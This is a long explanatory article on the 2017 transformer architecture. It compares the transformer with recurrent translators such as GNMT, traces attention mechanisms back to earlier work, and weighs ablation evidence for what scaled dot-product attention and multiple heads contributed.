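# What was new in the 2017 transformer and how much each part contributed

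## The 2017 model and how the contribution of a part is measured

The transformer is a neural network architecture, a plan for how a program that learns from examples arranges its calculations. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for machine translation, and most large language models now use some version of it. The transformer combined many existing parts, changed a few of them, and left out recurrence, the step-by-step processing that most leading translation models then used. How much each of these choices contributed to the improvement bears on whether progress in AI tends to come from single new ideas or from many smaller changes that happen to work well together.

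### How a recurrent network translated in 2016

The transformer replaced systems like GNMT, Google's translation system from 2016. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) describes a network in two halves. The encoder turns each word, or piece of a word, in the source sentence into a vector (a list of numbers). The decoder then produces the translation one piece at a time.

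Both halves of GNMT were recurrent networks (RNNs), which read a sequence one step at a time and carry a "hidden state" forward. Course slides from CMU (2025) give the basic update as

h_t = σ(W_h h_{t−1} + W_x x_t + b)

where x_t is the vector of the current word, h_{t−1} is the hidden state from the step before, the W's and b are numbers that the network learns, and σ is a function that squashes the result into a fixed range. A network learns by sending an error signal, the gradient, backwards through its calculations. In a plain RNN this signal tends to shrink at every step back, so the network struggles to learn links between words that stand far apart.

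The long short-term memory network (LSTM), the most used kind of RNN and the one in GNMT, eases this problem with a separate memory cell c:

c_t = f_t ⊙ c_{t−1} + i_t ⊙ i′_t
m_t = o_t ⊙ c_t

Here ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, i′_t is the candidate for new content, and m_t is the output. The three "gates" f_t, i_t and o_t hold values between 0 and 1, which the network computes from the current input and its previous output. When f_t is close to 1 and i_t is close to 0, the memory barely changes from one step to the next, so it can keep information about an early word for many steps.

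GNMT had eight LSTM layers in the encoder and eight in the decoder. Early recurrent translators compressed the whole source sentence into one vector (Çöltekin, 2025, lecture slides), but GNMT kept one vector per source piece and used attention to combine them. At each output step, a small network scored every source vector against the decoder's state. A softmax function turned the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the weighted average of the source vectors went to the decoder's layers. A final softmax gave a probability for every possible next piece.

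This design was slow because step 20 of an LSTM layer cannot begin until step 19 has finished, while graphics processors (GPUs) are fast only when they do many calculations at once. Wu and colleagues got around part of the problem by placing each layer on its own GPU, so that a higher layer could start on the early words while the layer below was still processing the later ones. This restricted the architecture, because a layer that reads the sentence in both directions has to wait for the whole layer beneath it to finish. Reading in both directions gives each word better context, but they used it only in the lowest encoder layer, since using it throughout would have left only two GPUs' worth of parallel work. Even so, a basic English-French model took about six days to train on 96 GPUs.

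### One sentence through the transformer

Uszkoreit (2017), in *Transformer*, a post on Google's research blog, used the example "I arrived at the bank after crossing the river". The correct French translation of "bank" here is *rive* (a shore), not *banque* (a financial institution), as shown by the word "river" four places later. A recurrent network must process every word in between before it can connect "bank" with "river".

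The transformer first splits the sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a learned vector, called an embedding, for each one. It then adds a second vector, the positional encoding, to mark the token's position, because nothing else in the encoder depends on word order.

The next part is self-attention, which is attention among the positions of one sequence. For "bank", the layer computes a query vector, compares it with a key vector for every token in the sentence, and uses the results as weights in an average of a third set of vectors, the values. If "river" receives a large weight, the new vector for "bank" contains information about the river after one step. Uszkoreit reported that the team observed this in its English-French model. The base transformer runs eight of these operations, called heads, in parallel on smaller projections of the same vectors.

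A feed-forward layer, a two-layer network applied to each position separately, then processes the result. Both the self-attention layer and the feed-forward layer have a residual connection, which adds the layer's input to its output so that signals and gradients can bypass the layer. Layer normalization follows each addition. It rescales the vector at each position to a standard mean and variance, then applies a learned scale and shift. The encoder repeats this arrangement six times.

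The decoder also has six layers. Suppose it has already produced *Je suis arrivé sur la*. Self-attention relates these words to one another, with a mask that hides later positions. Cross-attention then takes queries from the decoder and keys and values from the encoder's output, so the vector for "bank", which already carries information about the river, can influence the next French word. After the last decoder layer's feed-forward step, a softmax gives each token in the vocabulary a probability, and *rive* should now be more probable than *banque*.

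When translating, the transformer still writes one token after another, much as GNMT did. The difference in speed arises in training, when the correct translation is already available and the model can process every position of both sentences at once. The mask keeps it from using tokens it has yet to predict. An LSTM cannot process all positions at once because each of its states depends on the previous one.

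### The headline results

The main test was English-to-German translation on newstest2014, a set of news sentences from the 2014 Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation (WMT). BLEU, the usual score, runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human reference. Training cost is in FLOPs, or floating-point operations: single additions or multiplications of numbers. For comparison with the recurrent GNMT and with ConvS2S, a 2017 model that slides small windows (convolutions) along the sentence, Vaswani and colleagues gave these figures:

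| Model | Main mechanism | BLEU | Estimated training cost (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT | LSTM | 24.6 | 2.3 × 10^19 |
| ConvS2S | Convolution | 25.16 | 9.6 × 10^18 |
| Transformer (base) | Self-attention | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10^18 |
| Transformer (big) | Self-attention | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10^19 |

The big transformer scored 3.8 points higher than GNMT with the same estimated training compute. The base model beat GNMT by 2.7 points with about one seventh of the compute. These gaps are large for a benchmark on which researchers published gains of a point or less.

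The English-French results were more mixed. The base transformer scored 38.1, below both GNMT (39.92) and ConvS2S (40.46), although it used only a few percent of their training compute. The big model beat both, scoring 41.0 in the conference version by Vaswani and colleagues and 41.8 in the results table of a later revision.

The 2017 paper estimated the number of operations in the cost column by multiplying the training time by the number of GPUs and by an assumed speed for each type of GPU. The base model trained for 12 hours on eight P100 chips, at an assumed 9.5 trillion operations per second each, which gives the 3.3 × 10^18 in the table. The same method applied to GNMT's six days on 96 K80 chips, at 2.8 trillion operations per second each, gives the 1.4 × 10^20 that the paper lists for GNMT on English-French.

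This method counts a GPU that is idle for half of a training run the same as one that is busy throughout. That is the right way to count for someone paying for the GPUs, but it means the sevenfold saving over GNMT combines two gains. The transformer may need fewer operations to learn the same thing, and it keeps parallel hardware busier. LSTM steps have to run one after another, and GNMT's training was spread over 12 machines while the transformer used one, so the saving in arithmetic was probably less than sevenfold. The published numbers are not enough to separate the two gains.

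Another reason not to credit the architecture with the whole gap is that the two systems had different training recipes, meaning everything about training that is not architecture, such as the optimizer, batch size and regularization. The transformer's scores also came from averaging the weights of several late checkpoints of one training run, whereas GNMT's 24.6 was the mean score of eight separate runs.

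### What the authors claimed as new

The 2017 paper claims less novelty than its title suggests. Vaswani and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, the transformer was the first transduction model (one that turns a sequence into another sequence) "relying entirely on self-attention" to represent its input and output, without sequence-aligned recurrence or convolution. They did not claim to have invented attention or self-attention, and they cited earlier uses of self-attention in reading comprehension, summarization and other tasks. The model also has feed-forward layers, so "entirely" is best read as describing how information travels between the positions of a sentence.

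A footnote in the paper lists each author's contributions in unusual detail. Jakob Uszkoreit proposed replacing RNNs with self-attention and started the effort to test this idea. Noam Shazeer proposed scaled dot-product attention (the formula for comparing queries with keys), multiple heads, and the position signal that needs no learned parameters. Ashish Vaswani and Illia Polosukhin designed and built the first models, and the other four authors worked on variants of the model and on the code. At least by this account, the idea of dropping recurrence and the techniques that made the replacement work came from different people. The footnote does not mention residual connections or layer normalization, and the paper cites earlier work for both.

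The peer reviewers disagreed about what was new. In the reviews published by NeurIPS (2017), the machine learning conference that accepted the paper, one reviewer called the architecture "entirely novel". Another, who had reimplemented the model, thought that none of the underlying techniques was strikingly new and that the major achievement was combining them and working out the details needed to make the combination work. This reviewer also found that the learning-rate schedule seemed to matter a great deal, because simple gradient descent, which works fine for LSTMs, appeared to fail on the transformer. If that is right, the result depended partly on how the model was trained, as well as on its architecture.

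### The 2017 ablation table

An ablation is an experiment that removes or changes one part of a system and measures the change in performance. The paper's table of ablations starts from the base model, which has six layers in each half, eight heads and 65 million parameters (learned numbers). This model scored 25.8 BLEU on newstest2013, the development set. That score is not comparable with the 27.3 above, which came from different sentences and averaged checkpoints. The authors then trained 18 variants, in most cases changing only one setting. The settings they varied were the number of heads, the size of the keys, the number of layers, the width of the vectors, the size of the feed-forward layers, two kinds of regularization, and the type of position signal. A few settings had to change together. For example, variants with more heads had smaller heads, to keep the amount of computation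 constant.

The table also reports perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. A perplexity of 5 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were guessing among five equally likely tokens. Later studies of larger models mostly use the loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity. Perplexity and BLEU usually improve together, but label smoothing, a regularization method that discourages overconfident predictions, made perplexity worse and BLEU better.

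Most of the changes had small effects. Of the 18 variants, 15 stayed within one BLEU point of the base model and 13 within half a point, where chance could explain much of the difference. The table gives a single score for each variant, and one NeurIPS reviewer would have liked significance tests. When Wu and colleagues trained the same English-French GNMT model eight times, the best run scored 0.42 BLEU above the average, which gives a rough idea of the noise. They also found that a further round of training raised BLEU by 0.81 while human raters saw no improvement, so a gain of this size need not mean better translations. Both findings concern a different model and language pair, but they are a reason to treat the smaller differences in the 2017 table as weak evidence.

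The larger gap is that no row of the table removes self-attention, the feed-forward layers, the residual connections or layer normalization, and no row puts recurrence back. The table shows how sensitive a working transformer is to its sizes and settings, but it shows almost nothing about how much the main parts contributed to the lead over GNMT. It includes no controlled test of the paper's central decision to replace recurrence with self-attention.

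The team also ran experiments that it never published. According to NVIDIA's account of a 2024 panel, the co-author Llion Jones recalled that they had begun removing pieces of the model to see how much its performance would drop, and were surprised when it improved. In a Chinese version of the transcript on the news site BlockTempo, Jones mentions convolutions among the discarded pieces, and Vaswani adds that the team had started from a bare framework, added convolutions and later removed them. These recollections came seven years later, include no numbers and are partly in translation. They still suggest that the published design was what remained after much trial and error, and that convolution in particular was not worth keeping.

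### Four measures of contribution

Even a complete set of experiments would not give each part a single number, because "contribution" can mean at least four things.

**Removal** means taking a part out of the finished model, training again and recording the drop in performance. This measures how much the finished model depends on the part, which can be more than the part would add to another model. Everything else, including the learning rate, was tuned with the part in place, so training may fail without it.

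**Addition** means putting the part into an older model and recording the gain. This comes closer to answering what people in 2016 were missing. But it can understate a part's contribution, because the older model may lack whatever the part works well with.

A **swap** replaces the part with an alternative that does the same job, so the result depends on the alternative. The 2017 table has one clear swap, in which learned position vectors replaced fixed ones with almost no effect. This is evidence that the choice between the two hardly matters, but it doesn't show how the model would do with no position signal.

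**Compute saved** is the ratio of the training compute two models need to reach the same performance. It puts very different changes on one scale, although the ratio may vary with model size. The headline results allow only a rough estimate. The base transformer passed GNMT's German score with a seventh of the estimated training compute, so the ratio at equal performance, in GPU time, would be somewhat more than seven.

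The measures can disagree badly when parts interact. Take an invented case. An older model scores 20 BLEU. With part A added it scores 21, with part B added it scores 22, and with both it scores 26. The total gain is 6 points, and the shares come out as follows:

| Method | Share of A | Share of B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add each part alone to the older model | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Remove each part alone from the full model | 4 | 5 | 9 |
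| Add A first, then B | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Add B first, then A | 4 | 2 | 6 |

Part A accounts for a sixth of the six-point gain if it is added first and two thirds if it is added last. Both calculations are correct. They differ because three of the points appear only when both parts are present, and these points count toward whichever part is added last. Summing the gains from adding each part alone leaves out these three points, and summing the losses from removing each part alone counts them twice.

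Parts can also overlap, which causes the opposite error. Wu and colleagues tested two improvements to GNMT on their English-French development set: extra training by reinforcement learning, which rewarded good translations directly, and a better rule for choosing among candidate translations. Reinforcement learning added 1.7 BLEU under the old rule and 0.8 under the new one. The new rule added 1.1 before reinforcement learning and 0.2 after it. Together they added 1.9 points, but the gains from adding each one alone sum to 2.8, and the losses from removing each one alone sum to 1.0. They probably overlapped because both dealt with translations that left out part of the source sentence.

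One way to get a single figure for a part is to average its contribution over every possible order of adding the parts, which economists call the Shapley value. In the invented case, this gives 2.5 points to A and 3.5 to B. The method requires training a model for every combination of parts. Seven parts make 128 combinations, which would take 64 days on the machine that trained the base transformer, at the 12 hours that model took. Some combinations might not train at all. The averages would also hold only for the older model chosen as the starting point.

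## Attention before 2017 and what scaled dot-product attention added

By 2017, attention was standard in translation systems such as GNMT, and nearly all of the transformer's attention formula had already been published. The 2017 paper combined features that earlier models had used separately, and it divided the attention scores by a constant. It is hard to establish how much this division matters.

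### Additive attention

The early recurrent translators, with their single vector per source sentence, got worse as sentences got longer. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, kept one vector h_j for every source word and mixed these vectors afresh for each word of the translation. Before output word i, the model combines the decoder's state s_{i−1} with the source vectors in three steps:

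e_ij = v · tanh(W s_{i−1} + U h_j)
α_ij = exp(e_ij) / Σ_k exp(e_ik)
c_i = Σ_j α_ij h_j

GNMT later followed the same three steps: scores from a small network (here with learned numbers W, U and v), a softmax and a weighted average. The function tanh squashes each entry to between −1 and 1, and the sum inside it gives "additive" attention its name. Because every step is smooth, gradients can pass through it, and the model learns which source words matter without anyone labeling them. When the model translated "European Economic Area" as *zone économique européenne*, the largest weight for *zone* fell on "Area", two words later than in a word-for-word match.

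Bahdanau and colleagues cited one similar earlier mechanism, which Alex Graves had used in 2013 to generate handwriting. Its weights could move only forward through the text, a severe limit for translation, where word order changes.

After about five days of training on English-French, the model with attention scored 26.75 BLEU and the model without it 17.82. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the model with attention also had an encoder that read the sentence in both directions. In *Massive Exploration of Neural Machine Translation Architectures*, Britz, Goldie and colleagues (2017) trained several hundred recurrent models on English-German at Google, with four runs per setting, and found that reading in both directions added around one BLEU point. Removing attention from their standard model cut its score from 21.8 to 11.6 at best. Attention therefore probably accounted for most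 of the nine-point difference in 2014.

The transformer's cross-attention works in much the same way. In both models, the decoder's state supplies the query, and the source vectors supply the keys and values. But the 2014 model used the softmax weights to average the vectors h_j themselves, with no separate projection for values. Its encoder and decoder were also still recurrent, so the decoder could not produce the query for word i until it had finished word i−1.

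### Dot-product attention

Luong, Pham and Manning (2015), in *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation*, tried simpler ways to score a decoder state h against a source state h̄:

dot: h · h̄
general: h · (W h̄)
concat: v · tanh(W [h; h̄])

The last is close to additive attention. The first, the dot product, has no learned parameters. It multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, so the sum is large when the vectors point in similar directions.

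Vaswani and colleagues said they chose dot-product attention over additive attention because it is much faster in practice and takes less memory, although the two need a similar number of operations in theory. Additive attention has to apply tanh to a whole vector for every pair of positions, whereas a single matrix multiplication computes the dot products for all pairs, and graphics processors do matrix multiplication extremely well. The savings matter more in a model that compares every word with every other word in every layer than in one that uses attention only once per output word.

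The transformer's score is a version of the "general" score. If the query is W_Q x and the key is W_K y, their dot product equals x · (W_Qᵀ W_K y), which is the general score with W factored into two smaller matrices. This form was also in use before June 2017. The standard model of Britz and colleagues, published that March, projected both states with learned matrices and scored each pair by the dot product.

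Luong and colleagues reported a gain of 5.0 BLEU on English-German over a system without attention, from 14.0 to 19.0. Of this gain, 2.8 points came from ordinary attention over the whole sentence, 1.3 from feeding each step's attention result into the next step, and 0.9 from switching to "local" attention with the general score. Local attention first predicts a position in the source sentence and then attends only to the ten words on either side of it.

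The 2.8 points came from a scoring rule that computes the weights from the decoder's state alone, without comparing it with the source words. With the other improvements in place, replacing this rule with the dot product raised the score only from 18.1 to 18.6, and the general score lowered it to 17.3. The dot product's advantage grew to 1.2 points when the system used its attention weights to look up translations for rare words, so the dot product probably produced better weights. Matching queries to keys still added little here, although it does nearly all the routing of information in a transformer. One likely reason is that an LSTM's state already carries information about how far the translation has progressed.

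In these experiments, attention added between just under three and about ten BLEU points. The larger gains came from shallow models, whereas the model of Luong and colleagues had four LSTM layers and used dropout, a regularization method that randomly switches off parts of the network during training. It also read the source sentence in reverse, which makes the early words easier to translate. The data and the kind of attention also differed between experiments, so depth and training tricks explain at most part of the spread.

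### Memory networks and separate values

A different line of work, on answering questions, supplied the split between keys and values. Sukhbaatar, Szlam and colleagues (2015), in *End-To-End Memory Networks*, stored a short story as a list of sentences and gave each sentence two vectors, m_i for matching and c_i for output, from two learned tables. The question becomes a vector u, and the model repeats the following steps, which the paper calls a hop:

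p_i = softmax(u · m_i)
o = Σ_i p_i c_i
u_new = u + o

In one story, John drops the milk, takes it again and then moves to the hallway, and the question is where the milk is. The first two hops put weights of 0.88 and 1.00 on the sentence where John takes the milk, and the third put all its weight on the sentence where he moves to the hallway. Using three hops instead of one cut the average error over 20 kinds of question from 25.8% to 13.3%.

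This is dot-product attention with separate keys and values, in several layers, each of which adds its output to its input. The model also used learned vectors to mark the order of the sentences. It worked as a language model too, with single words as the stored items. On the Penn Treebank, a collection of news text, the best version reached a perplexity of 111, against 115 for an LSTM, and on text from Wikipedia it reached 147 against 154. The first result is the best of ten runs, chosen on validation data, and both datasets are tiny by later standards. The results still show that in 2015 a network without word-by-word recurrence could already compete with an LSTM at predicting text.

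The stored items in the memory network do not exchange information, and only the query vector u changes from hop to hop. In the sentence about the bank and the river, the stored vector for "bank" would be the same whether or not "river" appeared later. A transformer layer runs a query from every position and updates all the vectors at once, so the next layer compares vectors that already include some context from other words.

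*Key-Value Memory Networks for Directly Reading Documents* (Miller, Fisch and colleagues, 2016) used the terms "key" and "value" explicitly. Each item in the model's memory is a pair, with a key designed to match questions and a value designed to match answers. For a fact about a film, the key could be "Blade Runner, directed by" and the value "Ridley Scott". On questions about films, the model's accuracy was 93.9% when the facts came from a database and 76.2% when it read Wikipedia articles, compared with 78.5% and 69.9% for a memory network without this split.

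These gains are evidence that what makes an item easy to find can differ from what is worth retrieving. But they don't carry over directly to the transformer, because people chose what went into those keys and values, whereas the transformer computes both from a single vector per position using separate learned projections. The 2017 table doesn't include a model without the value projection, so it can't be used to estimate how much that projection contributed.

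### Attention within one sequence

All the models described so far use attention to read from a separate source sentence or memory. Cheng, Dong and Lapata (2016), in *Long Short-Term Memory-Networks for Machine Reading*, applied attention to the sentence the network was still reading. An ordinary LSTM uses only the previous step's state, but theirs keeps the states of all earlier words, scores each against the current word with additive attention, and uses the weighted averages in place of the previous state and memory cell. With one layer, this lowered perplexity on the Penn Treebank from 115 to 108.

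The same paper describes a decoder that attends to both its own earlier words and a source sentence, as a transformer decoder does. But the score for each word depends on the attention result for the word before, so the model still has to read one word at a time. Cheng and colleagues used self-attention to improve an LSTM's memory, and their model did not have the speed that later came from removing the LSTM.

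Within months, *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference* (Parikh, Täckström and colleagues, 2016) presented a model without recurrence for deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Its co-author Jakob Uszkoreit later proposed the transformer's replacement of RNNs. The model compares every word of one sentence with every word of the other by dot product, passes each word and its match through a feed-forward network, adds up the results and classifies the sum. It can process all the words in parallel. It reached 86.3% accuracy, the same as the LSTM of Cheng and colleagues, with about a ninth of the parameters.

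An optional extra step was self-attention in something close to its 2017 form. For words a_i and a_j of the same sentence, and a small feed-forward network F,

f_ij = F(a_i) · F(a_j)
a′_i = Σ_j softmax_j(f_ij + d_{i−j}) a_j

where d_{i−j} is a learned number that depends on the distance between the words, with one shared value for all distances above ten. This raised accuracy to 86.8%, a difference of about 49 sentence pairs in a test set of 9,824. Someone reading that result in 2016 would have had little reason to expect self-attention to replace the LSTM in translation.

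Unlike the transformer, Parikh and colleagues' model used the same network F for both sides of the comparison, so the score from word i to word j equaled the score from j to i, apart from the distance term. The transformer's separate query and key projections remove this restriction, so the score from "bank" to "river" can be high without the reverse being true. Parikh and colleagues' model also averaged the word vectors with no value projection, had a single self-attention layer, and output only one of three labels. It made little use of word order, and both versions wrongly classified "Horses ride in a carriage pulled by a dog" as following from a sentence in which horses pull a carriage with people and a dog in it.

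The term self-attention also covered a simpler operation. In the sentence embedding of Lin and colleagues (2017), which Vaswani and colleagues cite, a bidirectional LSTM processes the sentence and a small network scores each of its states. Several weighted averages of the states then represent the sentence. The scoring network acts as a fixed set of queries, the same for every sentence, so the attention step does not compare words with each other.

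Set side by side, the main models show which features were still missing where:

| Model | Score | Separate values | Words of one sequence attend to each other | No word-by-word recurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bahdanau and colleagues | Additive | No | No | No |
| Luong and colleagues | Dot product and others | No | No | No |
| Sukhbaatar and colleagues | Dot product | Yes | No | Yes |
| Miller and colleagues | Dot product | Yes | No | Yes |
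| Cheng and colleagues | Additive | Partly | Yes | No |
| Parikh and colleagues | Dot product | No | Optional | Yes |
| Vaswani and colleagues | Scaled dot product | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Every feature in the last row except the scaling has a precedent, but no earlier row has all of them. The table leaves out multiple heads and the number of layers, and the number of layers is arguably the bigger difference from Parikh and colleagues' model.

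### The claim for fast weights

Jürgen Schmidhuber, who co-invented the LSTM, argues that the "fast weight programmers" he described in the early 1990s anticipated what researchers now call linear attention. A fast weight programmer consists of two networks. The slow network learns by gradient descent, and its outputs change the fast network's weights as the input comes in.

The link to attention takes one line of algebra. Suppose each position attends to itself and to earlier positions, and leave out the softmax, so that the raw dot products serve as weights. The output at step t is then

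o_t = Σ_{i≤t} (k_i · q_t) v_i = (Σ_{i≤t} v_i k_iᵀ) q_t = W_t q_t

with W_t = W_{t−1} + v_t k_tᵀ

The term v_t k_tᵀ is an outer product, a matrix containing the product of every entry of v_t with every entry of k_t. The right-hand side is a fast network with weights W, to which a slow network adds one outer product per step. The left-hand side is attention without the softmax. The two sides give identical outputs for any input, so the claim holds for linear attention in this basic form.

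The 2017 transformer does have a softmax, however, and a small example shows its effect. Suppose the key (1, 0) stores the value 5 and the key (0.6, 0.8) stores the value 9. A query of (1, 0) matches the first key exactly, so the result should be near 5. Linear attention returns 1 × 5 + 0.6 × 9 = 10.4, which is larger than either stored value. With a softmax, the weights are about 0.60 and 0.40, and the result is 6.6. Training can sharpen the weights by making the query longer. At ten times the length, the softmax weights become 0.98 and 0.02 and the result is 5.07, while linear attention returns 104.

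The two also differ in memory. W has a fixed size, so keys begin to interfere with one another once they outnumber its columns. Softmax attention keeps every key and value, so it needs more computation and memory as the text gets longer.

The early work on fast weights also lacked a deep stack of layers, and its experiments in the early 1990s used small networks on artificial problems rather than tasks like translation. "Attention Is All You Need" cites Schmidhuber's work on the LSTM but not his work on fast weights, and it places its own attention in the line that runs from Bahdanau and colleagues. Fast weights are best seen as an early close relative of the transformer's attention. They are weak evidence that the transformer was available in 1991, since that would have required the softmax, the depth and far more computing power.

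### Dividing by the square root of the key size

The 2017 formula is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values as rows, and d_k is the number of entries in each key. Vaswani and colleagues wrote that existing dot-product attention was identical to theirs except for the division by √d_k.

Scaled dot-product attention divides each dot product by √d_k because dot products tend to grow in size with d_k, the number of entries in each query and key. If the entries are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, then each of the d_k products in the sum has variance 1, so the sum has variance d_k and a typical size of √d_k. In the base transformer d_k is 64, so without the division, untrained scores would typically be around 8 or −8.

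If two positions have raw scores of 8 and 0, the softmax gives them weights of about 0.9997 and 0.0003, so the second position has almost no influence. Dividing the scores by √64 = 8 first reduces them to 1 and 0, and the weights become about 0.73 and 0.27. Before training, the model's random initial parameters determine which score is higher, and a model that puts 99.97% of its weight on an arbitrary word is likely to have trouble learning.

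The gradient shows why. With two positions, a weight p changes at the rate p(1 − p) as its score changes, which is about 0.0003 for the unscaled scores and 0.20 for the scaled ones. Dividing the scores by 8 also divides the gradient that reaches the query and key by 8, but the resulting 0.025 is still about 70 times the unscaled figure. Vaswani and colleagues suspected this was the reason but did not test it.

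The evidence they cited was the comparison by Britz and colleagues, who varied the size of the projected vectors in their recurrent translator. The average BLEU scores were:

| Size | Dot product, unscaled | Additive |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 22.03 | 22.23 |
| 256 | 22.33 | 22.33 |
| 512 | 21.78 | 22.47 |
| 1024 | 18.22 | 22.10 |

The drop at 1024 is far too large to be chance, since the four runs differed by only a few hundredths of a point. It also fits the explanation, because tanh limits how much the inputs can increase an additive score, while a dot product has no such limit. But Britz and colleagues did not test a scaled version, so their results don't show whether dividing by √d_k solves the problem.

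Unscaled dot products can work even with large vectors. Luong and colleagues used them between states with 1,000 entries. In their model that attends to the whole sentence, this was the best of the scoring rules they reported, but in one of the local variants it failed in both runs. It may have succeeded in the first model because the outputs of a standard LSTM lie between −1 and 1 and are often small, which keeps their dot products well below what the variance argument predicts. The transformer's layer normalization keeps the entries at a variance of about 1 before the projections, at least early in training, so the argument fits the transformer better than it fits the recurrent models that the evidence comes from.

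Earlier results suggest that a softmax over dot products can hinder learning. Sukhbaatar and colleagues sometimes began training with the softmax removed from the attention layers and restored it once progress stopped. This cut the error on one kind of question from 52.1% to 1.6%, and the average error across all 20 kinds from 20.3% to 16.3%. They thought it helped the model avoid poor solutions early in training. The results are consistent with the saturation explanation but don't rule out others.

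None of this measures what the scaling contributed to the transformer. The base model's keys have 64 entries, half the smallest size in the table above, 128, where the unscaled dot product was only 0.2 points behind. Small problems might add up in a transformer because it has many more attention layers than those recurrent models, but that is a guess. A direct test would train the same transformer with and without the division, but the 2017 ablations don't include this comparison.

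Even that test would need care, because dividing the scores by 8 has the same effect as making the numbers in the query projection eight times smaller. A model without the division can therefore represent exactly the same functions. The division affects only where training starts and how fast the scores change during training. If an unscaled transformer failed to train, smaller starting values and a different learning rate might fix the problem. The scaling is best thought of as a simple way to make dot-product attention trainable at any key size, and other methods might have done the same.

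"Attention Is All You Need" reports results for smaller key sizes with the scaling in place. Cutting the key size from 64 to 32 lowered the score on the development set from 25.8 to 25.4 BLEU, and cutting it to 16 lowered the score to 25.1. Perplexity also got worse, from 4.92 to 5.01 and 5.16, which makes a chance result less likely. The smaller models had fewer parameters, 60 and 58 million instead of 65 million, so part of the loss may reflect size alone. However, halving the width of the feed-forward layers removed 12 million parameters and also lowered the score by 0.4 BLEU, so the five million removed by the first cut in key size seem to have mattered more per parameter.

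The dot product's advantage was its speed. Vaswani and colleagues concluded that judging whether two positions match is not easy, and that a more sophisticated function than the dot product might do it better. The results of Britz and colleagues also suggest this, since additive attention equaled or beat the dot product at every size they tried.

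## Multiple attention heads

Each attention layer in the transformer applies scaled dot-product attention several times in parallel, to different projections of the same vectors. Multiple heads have a stronger claim to being new in 2017 than most parts of the transformer, and they are one of the few parts whose contribution the ablation table measures.

### How the heads work

In the base model, the vector at each position has 512 entries. A self-attention layer processes these vectors in four steps:

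1. Each of the eight heads multiplies every vector by three learned matrices of its own, which produces a query, a key and a value with 64 entries each.
2. Each head applies scaled dot-product attention to its own queries, keys and values.
3. The layer joins the eight results for each position end to end, which gives a vector of 8 × 64 = 512 entries.
4. One more learned matrix, W_O, mixes the results of the different heads.

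With the position vectors as the rows of X, this is

head_i = Attention(X W_Qi, X W_Ki, X W_Vi)
output = [head_1; …; head_8] W_O

Eight heads have as many parameters as one full-width head and need about as much computation. The eight query matrices have 512 × 64 entries each, or 262,144 in total, the same as the single matrix that one head with 512-entry queries would need. The key and value matrices match in the same way, and W_O doesn't change. Scoring one pair of positions takes 64 multiplications in each of the eight heads, or 512 in total, as it would in a single wide head. The only extra work is computing and storing eight attention weights for each pair of positions instead of one.

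Vaswani and colleagues argued that a single head has trouble picking up different kinds of information from different positions because it averages them together. In "The dog chased the cat", for example, the vector for "chased" should record who chased whom. If a single head gives "dog" and "cat" equal weight, it produces the average of their two values. "The cat chased the dog" gives the same average, leaving aside any information the values carry about word order and context. With two heads, one can find the subject and the other the object, and their results go into separate parts of the joined vector.

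A model with one head per layer can still work around this problem. It can give the two words unequal weights, use the position signals in their vectors, and retrieve in the next layer information that this layer missed. We can therefore expect one head to do worse than eight, but we can't tell from this argument by how much.

Splitting also limits each head, since a head with 64-entry keys can compare two words in fewer ways than one with 512-entry keys. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) formalizes this trade-off. Dividing a fixed total key size among several heads reduces interference between the relations the layer has to represent, but very small heads have their own limits. An intermediate number of heads should therefore work best.

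### Earlier models with several attention results

Three months before the transformer, Lin, Feng and colleagues (2017), in *A Structured Self-attentive Sentence Embedding*, computed several weighted averages of the same LSTM states:

A = softmax(W_2 tanh(W_1 Hᵀ))
M = A H

The rows of H are the LSTM's states, and each row of A is a separate set of weights over them. Models with many rows in A did clearly better than models with one, although accuracy was similar with 10 to 30 rows.

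The rows tended to duplicate one another, so Lin and colleagues added a penalty for overlapping weights. When predicting star ratings from Yelp reviews, their 30-row model reached 64.21% accuracy with the penalty and 61.74% without it. An LSTM with no attention reached 61.99%. The transformer has no such penalty. Its separate projections may help keep the heads from duplicating one another, though later pruning studies found a lot of redundancy among them.

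The repeated hops of memory networks are a looser precedent. The hops run in sequence, as *Gated End-to-End Memory Networks* (2016) describes, so a later hop can use the result of an earlier one. Heads in the same layer run at the same time, so they cannot use each other's results. In a transformer, the stacked layers correspond to the hops, and the heads correspond to Lin and colleagues' rows.

The 2017 paper added separate projections of queries, keys and values for every head. It also replaced Lin and colleagues' fixed queries with queries computed from the words, and it made the heads narrow enough that using more of them added almost no computation. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, credit Vaswani and colleagues with introducing multi-head attention. That seems right, although the earlier models were already fairly close to it.

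### How much the number of heads matters

The 2017 ablations include four variants of the base model with different numbers of heads and the same amount of computation:

| Heads | Key size | Perplexity | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | 5.29 | 24.9 |
| 4 | 128 | 5.00 | 25.5 |
| 8 (base) | 64 | 4.92 | 25.8 |
| 16 | 32 | 4.91 | 25.8 |
| 32 | 16 | 5.01 | 25.4 |

Going from one head to eight added 0.9 BLEU, and four heads gave two thirds of that gain. The score fell again at 32 heads, probably because the smaller keys limited each head's capacity. Cutting the key size to 16 with eight heads also lowered the score.

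The 0.9 points lost with a single head are a third of the base model's 2.7-point lead over GNMT. If the loss were the same on the main test set, a single-head transformer would still have beaten GNMT by about 1.8 points. This is a rough estimate, because the two gaps were measured on different sentences and the other settings may have suited eight heads best. But it suggests that multiple heads improved the transformer and were not necessary for it to beat the LSTM.

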